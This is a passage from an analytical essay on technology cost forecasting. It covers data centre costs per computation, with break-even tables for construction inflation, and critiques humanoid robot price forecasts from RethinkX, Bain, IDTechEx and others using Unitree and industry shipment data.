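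Baumol saw the same thing happen in computing. He cites estimates that software writing and other hand work grew from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80% during the 1970s, as hardware became cheaper. That change implies that hardware spending fell by about 24% a year relative to spending on hand work. These are rough estimates, and they don't measure prices alone, because budgets also depend on how much computing firms bought. Baumol adds that cheaper computing makes other industries more productive, which pushes up the relative cost of work that still needs the same hours. The rate at which the slow part's cost changes may therefore depend on how fast the other parts improve, which the simple sum leaves out.

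### A data centre, per watt and per computation

A data centre has slow parts too, but there is a complication that helps its owner. Builders price a site per watt, while its users want computation, and each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. So

building cost per computation = building cost per watt ÷ computing per watt

If construction costs rise by a fraction g a year and computing per watt grows by a fraction h, the building's cost per computation changes by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + h) − 1. It stops falling when g equals h, which means construction costs would have to rise 29% a year on the lower estimate of h, or 40% on the higher one, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

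| Yearly rise in construction cost per watt | Building cost per computation, if computing per watt grows 29% | Building cost per computation, if computing per watt grows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (US, average of the past ten years) | −19% | −26% |
| 7% (world, 2020 to 2025) | −17% | −24% |
| 13% (US, 2026) | −12% | −19% |
| 29% | 0% | −8% |
| 40% | +9% | 0% |

Even in their recent surge, American construction costs rose at less than half the break-even rate. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a stockbroker's newsletter, puts the cost of the building and its systems at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up 47% from $7.7 million in 2020. If computing per watt grew 29% a year over that period, the building's cost per computation fell by 68%. With the same growth in computing per watt, the price of electricity could double every three years, a rise of 26% a year, and the power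 for each computation would still get slightly cheaper.

The break-even is an average over several chip generations, and a single generation can fall short of it. For example, Nvidia's Rubin chip does not clearly beat its predecessor on peak operations per joule. By that measure, a 13% rise in construction costs between the two chips would have made the building more expensive per computation.

The change in the total also depends on each part's share of it. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 1-gigawatt site spends $5.02 billion a year on servers, $1.17 billion on networking, $1.39 billion on the building and $0.59 billion on electricity. Most of the remaining $0.34 billion goes on taxes, maintenance and staff. Servers and networking make up about 73% of the yearly cost, the building and remaining costs 20%, and electricity 7%. Unlike shares of the purchase price, these yearly shares account for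 the building lasting longer than the servers.

We now assume that equipment gives 49% more computing per dollar each year, the cost per watt of the building and upkeep rises 1% a year after inflation, and the price of electricity stays level. The last two columns differ only in how fast computing per watt improves. In the last column, chips keep getting cheaper but become only slightly more efficient.

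| Cost of a fixed amount of computation | Today | After ten years, computing per watt +29% a year | After ten years, computing per watt +10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $73 | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| Building and upkeep | $20 | $1.75 | $8.50 |
| Electricity | $7 | $0.55 | $2.70 |
| Total | $100 | $3.65 | $12.55 |
| Total if the starting rate continued | | $2.80 | $4.30 |

In the middle column, the yearly decline slows only from 30% to 26%, because even the building's cost per computation falls by more than 20% a year. The data centre avoids the robot's slowdown as long as chips keep getting more efficient. If they do not, the building and electricity come to make up most of the cost, and projecting the starting rate forward underestimates the total by a factor of about three.

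The 49% figure is the least certain input because it covers only chips, and only the period before the steepest rise in memory prices. With the longer-run figure of 32%, the total after ten years is about $6.85 instead of $3.65. In that case the decline hardly slows, because equipment, building and electricity costs per computation fall at similar speeds.

Sustained construction inflation above the break-even would be hard to notice at first. If building and upkeep costs per watt rose 50% a year while computing per watt grew 29% a year, total cost per computation would still fall by 22% in the first year, because equipment makes up most of it. By the tenth year, building and upkeep alone would cost $90, and nearly all the earlier savings would be gone.

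### What the sum leaves out

Engineers can redesign a product to remove a part whose cost falls slowly, and they have most reason to try once that part makes up most of the total. A redesign that cut the robot's mechanical cost by a quarter would bring the total after ten years to about $37, the same as the simple extrapolation gave. If such redesigns continue, the total can therefore keep to its past trend for longer than the trends in its parts imply. Ferioli and colleagues suggest that this is part of the history of solar modules, since competition directs research towards the most expensive component and each replacement begins a new period of learning. They point to thin-film modules, which researchers developed because crystalline silicon was expensive. But crystalline silicon then became cheap too and kept almost the whole market, so the substitutes developed for an expensive part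 do not always replace it.

Adding up the parts also works only if a change in one doesn't affect the others, which isn't true of wind power. In the studies that Ferioli and colleagues reviewed, the average learning rate was 7% for making turbines, 9% for turbines installed on site and 13% for the electricity they produced. A better blade may cost more and still lower the cost of electricity by catching more wind. AI memory may work the same way, since a chip with more memory costs more but spends less time waiting for data. Forecasts should therefore use the cost per unit of useful output, as the data centre calculation does, not just the cost of the machine.

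#### Shares taken during a shortage

Cost shares are calculated from prices, which a shortage can distort. Suppose that $30 of the robot's $80 in mechanical parts is a temporary surcharge because too few factories make precision gears. Without the surcharge, the total after ten years would be $31 at the same rates of decline, instead of the $49.50 that a forecaster would predict by treating the surcharge as permanent.

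A shortage of a part that gets cheaper quickly distorts the forecast less than a shortage of one that gets cheaper slowly. If $10 of the $20 in electronics were a memory surcharge, removing it would lower the ten-year figure by only 50 cents, because the electronics would cost only $1 by then. The recent rise in memory's share of AI chip costs will matter in the long run only if memory does not go back to getting cheaper quickly. Forecasts also should not treat a fall in sellers' margins as a yearly trend, because competition could remove Nvidia's large profit only once.

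#### Cheaper units, larger bills

All of these totals are for one robot or a fixed amount of computation. Engineers who ran large parallel computers in the 1980s objected to Amdahl's law because it assumes a fixed problem size, while people with a faster machine usually give it a bigger problem. Buyers of AI chips have likewise bought more computing as it became cheaper. Epoch AI's chip data imply that from early 2023 to late 2025, the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 60%, while quarterly purchases rose to about 40 times their earlier level and quarterly spending rose to 16 times. Purchases grew partly because prices fell and partly because the models became much more useful.

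Total spending rises whenever the amount bought grows faster than performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so spending has to grow roughly 70% a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

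This spending in turn affects how fast these costs change, because larger orders give chip factories more experience but also prolong the shortages that make buildings cost more per watt.

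## How well do forecasts that borrow another product's curve hold up?

To forecast a robot's cost part by part, you need a rate of decline for each part, and humanoid robots have been on sale for only about three years. Most forecasters therefore borrow the record of an older product that became cheap. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The new product resembles an old one.
2. The old product's cost fell by a learning rate L with each doubling of cumulative output.
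3. Cumulative output of the new product will double N times by a given date.
4. On that date the new product will cost today's cost × (1 − L)^N.

With a cost of $45,000 today, a learning rate of 20% and five doublings, the forecast is $14,700.

Forecasters usually rely on judgement to decide which older product a new one resembles, and that choice largely determines the forecast. The table starts with a robot whose parts cost $45,000 and projects that cost over ten years using the past price changes of five older products.

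| Borrowed record | Change | Robot parts after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% a year | $300 |
| Solar modules | −10% a year | $16,600 |
| Electric car parts | −50% to −60% in a decade | $18,000–22,500 |
| Industrial robot arms, 1990–2005 | −5% a year | $27,000 |
| Electric motors in the US | roughly level after inflation | about $45,000 |

A humanoid robot contains transistors and motors, comes off an assembly line like a car, and does some of the same work as an industrial arm, so a forecaster could defend borrowing the curve from any of these rows. Solar modules are less like a humanoid than their popularity as a model suggests. They became cheap partly because wafers got thinner and factories got bigger. Robot makers can also build bigger factories, but they can't make a gear that carries a person's weight much thinner.

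Even when two products are well matched, the learning rate of one may not apply to the other. Early solar firms relied partly on wafers that chipmakers had rejected, and no similar source of cheap material is in sight for gearboxes. The number of times production will double is equally uncertain, because it depends on sales, which depend on the price being forecast.

Forecasters of AI costs rely less on other products' curves, since chips have a long record of their own. Sam Altman compared AI with the transistor in *Three Observations*, but most of the fall in the price of a given AI ability comes from better algorithms. Algorithms have no cumulative output, so a curve that ties cost to each doubling of output doesn't apply to them.

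### Solar panels and batteries

The boldest robot forecasts come from RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technologies displace old ones. Its *How much will robots cost in the future* (2026) attributes falling robot prices to the experience curves that made solar panels and batteries cheap. It forecasts that an hour of robot work will cost less than $1 before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. Seba, Dorr and Libby gave the rate behind such figures in *Near-zero cost labor*. They start at $2 to $10 an hour in 2025 and roughly estimate at least a tenfold improvement every eight years.

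A tenfold fall in eight years is 25% a year, well over twice the pace of solar modules. If the cost of robots fell 23% with each doubling of the number built, as it did for solar modules, going from $10 to 10 cents would take about 17.5 doublings. The world had built roughly 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, so it would need to have built about 3.5 billion by 2041. Seba and colleagues assume that the first robots last three years. If later ones lasted six, about 600 million would be enough.

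Those numbers are consistent with the rest of the scenario, in which robots do as much work as all humans by the end of the 2030s. But the sales forecast depends on cheap robots and the price forecast depends on huge sales, so neither is evidence for the other.

Ten cents an hour would also have to cover repairs, electricity, interest and insurance. RethinkX assumes the robot works 22 hours a day for five years, or 40,150 hours, so those costs and the robot itself could total only about $4,000. An insurance premium of $1,105 a year would by itself come to 14 cents an hour.

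As evidence that the fall has begun, RethinkX cites an estimate from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that the cost of making a humanoid fell 40% in 2025, when analysts had expected 15% to 20%. But Goldman Sachs (2024) published the 40% reduction in January 2024. It credited cheaper components, more suppliers and better designs, and cut both ends of its cost range by 40%, from $50,000–250,000 to $30,000–150,000. Unitree, now one of the two largest makers, had sold five humanoids at the time, so hardly any of the reduction can have come from experience in building them.

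The bank also raised its forecast for the 2035 market from $6 billion to $38 billion and quadrupled its shipment forecast to 1.4 million robots. Forecast revenue per robot therefore rose from about $17,000 to $27,000, even though the bank had just lowered its estimate of parts costs.

### Electric cars

Qian (2025) reports in *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* that the consultancy Bain expects humanoid robots to follow a similar trend to electric cars, whose parts became 50% to 60% cheaper in a decade. Bain expects the cost of a humanoid's parts to fall from $40,000–50,000 to $10,000–20,000 by 2035.

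Bain separately expects roller screws and six-axis force sensors, which make up about 40% of a humanoid's cost, to become 70% to 80% cheaper. If the other 60% followed the electric car's cost curve, the total would fall by 58% to 68%, close to Bain's forecast of 60% to 70%.

The battery is the weak point in applying electric cars' cost curve to humanoids. If the battery made up half of an electric car's parts cost in 2015 and then became 75% cheaper, the other parts would have needed to become only 35% cheaper for the total to fall by 55%. In a humanoid, the battery is 5% to 10% of the parts cost, so a cheaper battery can reduce the total only slightly.

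Bain's volume forecast has the opposite effect. The world's stock of electric cars doubled about six times between 2015 and 2025, so a 55% fall equals a learning rate of about 12.5% per doubling. Bain expects sales of 6 million humanoids in 2035, and steady growth to that level would take about 9.5 doublings. The table applies the car's record to $45,000 of robot parts in several ways.

| How the record is applied | Parts cost in 2035 |
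|---|---|
| Same total fall as the car | $18,000–22,500 |
| Same fall in each part, with a battery share of 7% | $28,000 |
| Same learning rate, 9.5 doublings | $13,000 |
| Same learning rate in each part, 9.5 doublings | $22,000 |
| Bain's forecast | $10,000–20,000 |

So Bain's range is possible, but mostly if the world buys millions of humanoids a year and their joints get cheaper as fast as car batteries did. Estimates also start from different costs. Bank of America put a humanoid's parts at $35,000 at the end of 2025 if most came from China, and forecast $13,000 to $17,000 "by 2030-2035", according to Outlook Business's *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. The cost would have to fall 16% a year to reach the middle of that range in 2030, but only 8% a year to reach it in 2035.

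### The IDTechEx forecast

The market research firm IDTechEx expects the average selling price of a humanoid to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. The article names no older product as a model, but the forecast implies a curve:

ln(114,700 ÷ 37,000) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.19 a year

That is 17% a year, nearly twice the log rate of solar modules. Whether it is plausible depends on how many humanoids the world builds, and the counts differ. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists shipments of 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports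 nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC.

Unitree had sold 415 humanoid robots by the end of 2024, so 2,500 is a reasonable guess for the whole industry by then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that customers installed about 16,000 that year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Together, these figures give a rough running total of 56,500, or 4.5 doublings in under two years.

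TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) cites a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected more than 250,000 in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant annual rate between those two figures, cumulative shipments would reach about 710,000 by the end of 2030, or 8.2 doublings from 2,500.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to reach $37,000 | Growth in cumulative output | Robots needed | Price in 2030 after 8.2 doublings |
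|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 | 34 times | 85,000 | $18,600 |
| 15% | 7.0 | 125 times | 310,000 | $30,500 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 1,700 times | 4.3 million | $48,600 |

At a 20% learning rate, the industry would build enough robots to reach $37,000 by early 2027. Reaching it by 2030 would take a rate of about 13%, so the forecast is fairly cautious by this count.

Factory plans barely change this result. Tesla says it wants a line that can make a million Optimus robots a year. Running that line at full capacity in 2030, on top of everyone else's output, would add only about 1.3 doublings. Unitree plans to spend about $86 million on a new factory, but its draft share prospectus (Unitree, 2026) gives no fixed capacity for its existing lines because the company moves workers between them as orders change.

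The forecast depends much more on what counts as experience. More than 4 million industrial robots are at work around the world, most with six joints, so their makers have already built at least 25 million joints. Some 710,000 humanoids with 28 joints each would add 20 million. Even with further sales of industrial arms, cumulative output of robot joints would double fewer than one and a half times by 2030. At a 15% learning rate, joints would become about 20% cheaper, compared with 73% if only humanoids are counted. Counting only humanoids assumes that nothing the gear industry learned before them is useful. However, humanoid joints are lighter than those in most factory arms and take more shocks, so the true figure probably lies between 20% and 73%.

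The humanoid price record is also very short, with only about two yearly price changes. For a trend estimated from two changes, the error formula from the hindcasts, with the noise typical of a product that improves this fast, gives a one-standard-deviation range of $12,000 to $115,000 in 2030. The upper end equals the 2024 price. With five changes, the range would be $16,000 to $86,000. The formula was not made for such a short record, but the result suggests that two years of prices can establish little.

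### Cheaper robots or smaller ones

RethinkX also cites a leading manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. The figures match those of Unitree, whose prospectus lets readers separate price from production cost.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 5 | 410 | 3,551 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,700 | 167,600 |
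| Production cost per robot (yuan) | 73,200 | 82,300 | 62,200 |
| Gross profit per robot (yuan) | 520,200 | 178,400 | 105,400 |

The $85,000 is the average price of five robots, sold when hardly any other company had a humanoid on the market. Between 2023 and 2025 the price fell 72%, while the production cost fell 15%. The 2023 figures cover too few robots to mean much, but the price also fell by much more than the production cost from 2024 to 2025. The average price dropped by 93,100 yuan in that period. Lower production costs account for about a fifth of the drop, and the rest came out of gross profit.

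Unitree gives three reasons for the lower prices. It sold more of the mid-sized G1, which has a lower price, cost and margin than the full-size H1. Its production costs fell. It also cut prices in 2025 to strengthen its market position.

The learning rate calculated from production costs depends on which robots are counted. Cumulative humanoid sales doubled about 3.3 times between the end of 2024 and September 2025, so a 24% fall in cost gives a learning rate of 8%. But Unitree's humanoids share components with its four-legged robots. If both types are counted since 2022, cumulative output doubled only 1.4 times, which gives 18%. The growing share of small robots affects both figures.

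A change in the mix of models sold can halve the average price even if no model's price changes. Roland Berger expects an advanced humanoid to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and an entry-level one, 120 to 140 centimetres tall, for $8,000 to $10,000. If entry-level robots went from none of the market to 80% of it, the average price would fall from $25,000 to about $12,000.

Humanoids at the opposite end of the market cost much more. UBTech, a Chinese maker of full-size humanoids for factories, sold 921 of them for 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or about $95,000 each including services, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). The same figures imply a price of about 850,000 yuan a year earlier, when UBTech sold only about 45 robots, so its price fell by roughly a quarter.

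IDTechEx's curve passes through $79,000 in 2026, so UBTech is behind it. But Unitree's average price in 2025 was already below the $37,000 forecast for 2030. AgiBot, the other leading maker, had close to 2 billion yuan in revenue in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so it cannot have averaged more than about $31,000 per robot. IDTechEx's forecast covers car factories, logistics and homes. Its high starting price makes more sense for robots like Tesla's Optimus, which IDTechEx had estimated at $120,000 to $150,000, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Humanoid Robots 2025-2035*. Prices are either four years ahead of the forecast or behind it, depending on which robots go into the average.

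The cheapest models show the same split. Noetix Robotics sells the Bumi for under 10,000 yuan, but it is 94 centimetres tall, weighs about 12 kilograms and is meant for education and companionship. TMTPost's *Unitree Leads Price War as Robotics Industry Eyes Mass Adoption* quotes an industry figure who argues that the cost of robots for factories and households "has not actually decreased". Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, warned in August 2026 that the company's humanoids were not ready for large-scale factory work and were still less efficient than people at simple assembly, according to Caixin's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026).

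The leading makers do not seem to be selling below production cost. Unitree earned a gross margin of 63% on humanoids in 2025, and UBTech earned 45% across its whole business in the first half of 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* names Unitree as one of the few profitable Chinese makers, so most of their rivals lose money. These losses are weak evidence of dumping, because a company can earn a margin on every robot and still make a loss after research and marketing. They do suggest that some current prices are too low to pay for developing the next model.

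### Robots that build robots

RethinkX expects the fall in cost to speed up when robots build robots, mine the materials and generate the energy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast such an economy could grow, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumed that AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, that robots did all the physical work, and that firms reinvested everything they made. Under these assumptions, output would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays.

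This is an estimate of how fast output could double, so it helps estimate N but not the learning rate. One doubling a year with a 20% learning rate lowers costs by 20% a year, which is fast but slower than the RethinkX curve. Binder's model includes no learning, since it keeps production methods as they were in 2017. Growth in the model also doesn't depend on cheap robots, because a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow it. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

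A simple calculation shows how far robots could lower their own cost. Suppose a $30,000 robot takes 600 hours of human work at $30 an hour, counting every stage from the mine to final assembly, and $12,000 of everything else, such as interest, profit and payments for land and ore. Robots then take over all 600 hours and work as fast as people. With yearly costs of 35% of the purchase price and 4,400 working hours a year,

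price = $12,000 + 600 × (0.35 × price ÷ 4,400)

The price comes to about $12,600. Replacing human labour cuts the cost by 58%, but nearly all of that saving happens only once. Cheaper robots reduce the cost of the remaining labour, but it is already less than 5% of the total. Further reductions have to come from the other $12,000, through competition, lower interest or designs that use less of everything.

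Interest rates could even rise. Binder's calculation relies on John von Neumann's model of a growing economy, in which the interest rate equals the growth rate. If investors could double their money in a year by building factories, they would want the same return from a robot. At 100% interest, the yearly payment on a $10,000 robot that lasts five years is about $10,300, compared with $2,500 at 8%. For a robot working 22 hours a day, that is $1.29 an hour instead of 31 cents. The number of robots could grow very quickly while the price of an hour of their work stayed well above what RethinkX expects.

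### What the record of experts supports

Defenders of steep forecasts reply that experts were too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries for years, and that sceptics about robots are repeating the mistake. Humanoid shipments give them some support. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments for 2030, a number makers passed in the first nine months of 2026. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast 1,000 for 2025, but counts for that year range from 13,000 (Omdia, according to Fortune, 2026) to 16,000 (Counterpoint). Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 for China and raised it to 28,000 and then to 50,000 by June, according to a report on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

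The same source gives Morgan Stanley's forecast for China in 2030 as 446,000 robots worth $15 billion. That is about $34,000 each, close to IDTechEx's forecast, even though the bank had just more than tripled its shipment forecast for 2026. Shipments have grown faster than experts expected, but the price of a robot that can do factory work has not clearly fallen faster than expected.

Extending a product's own cost curve is different from borrowing another product's. When Meng and colleagues found that statistical models beat expert judgement, each model extended a technology's own past costs. Solar forecasters who trusted the trend also had decades of solar prices to work from. Nobody has shown that a curve taken from a different product beats an expert who knows the new one. Solar and batteries are also famous partly because their costs fell faster than forecast, while nuclear power, which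 cost more than experts expected, is rarely used as a model for robots. The defenders are right that expert pessimism is not a reason to dismiss a steep fall in costs, but past pessimism about solar does not show which curve robots will follow.

### Building a better analogy

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by matching parts instead of whole products. They can use the cost curve of car lidar for a robot's lidar and that of car batteries for its battery. For its strain-wave gears, they need the cost record of other precision gears, even if that record is short and disappointing.

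The forecaster should also choose the reference class before looking at its learning rates, by writing down what matters for cost, such as design complexity and how much each unit varies, and then including every product that qualifies. A class of complex machines with heavily loaded moving parts would include both Unitree's four-legged robots, with a learning rate of 15% to 21%, and Danish wind turbines, with 5%. Sievert and colleagues worked in this order, starting from specialists' judgements of each component's design, and their projected ranges overlapped well with the actual costs of three energy technologies.

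A range shows the uncertainty in a forecast better than a single figure does, and each end should come from a named record. The table gives a range for $45,000 of humanoid parts, split according to McKinsey's cost shares. The slow case holds the cost of the frame, battery and wiring level and applies the price decline of industrial robot arms to everything else. The fast case uses the 11% annual decline that a 15% learning rate implies for China's new joint modules, the 22% annual decline in RoboSense's lidar prices since 2022, and the 5% annual decline of industrial arms for the rest.

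| Parts | Cost today | After ten years, slow | After ten years, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | $22,500 | $13,500 | $7,000 |
| Sensors and computing | $12,200 | $7,300 | $1,000 |
| Frame, battery, wiring and other parts | $10,300 | $10,300 | $6,200 |
| Total | $45,000 | $31,100 | $14,200 |

Bain's figure of $10,000 to $20,000 overlaps with only the cheapest third of this range. The fast case for actuators requires output of the new joints to double about every 16 months for a decade. Car and appliance makers have grown that fast for a few years at a time, but rarely for ten. Yearly prices for one unchanged joint would show which column the industry is following, but no manufacturer publishes them.
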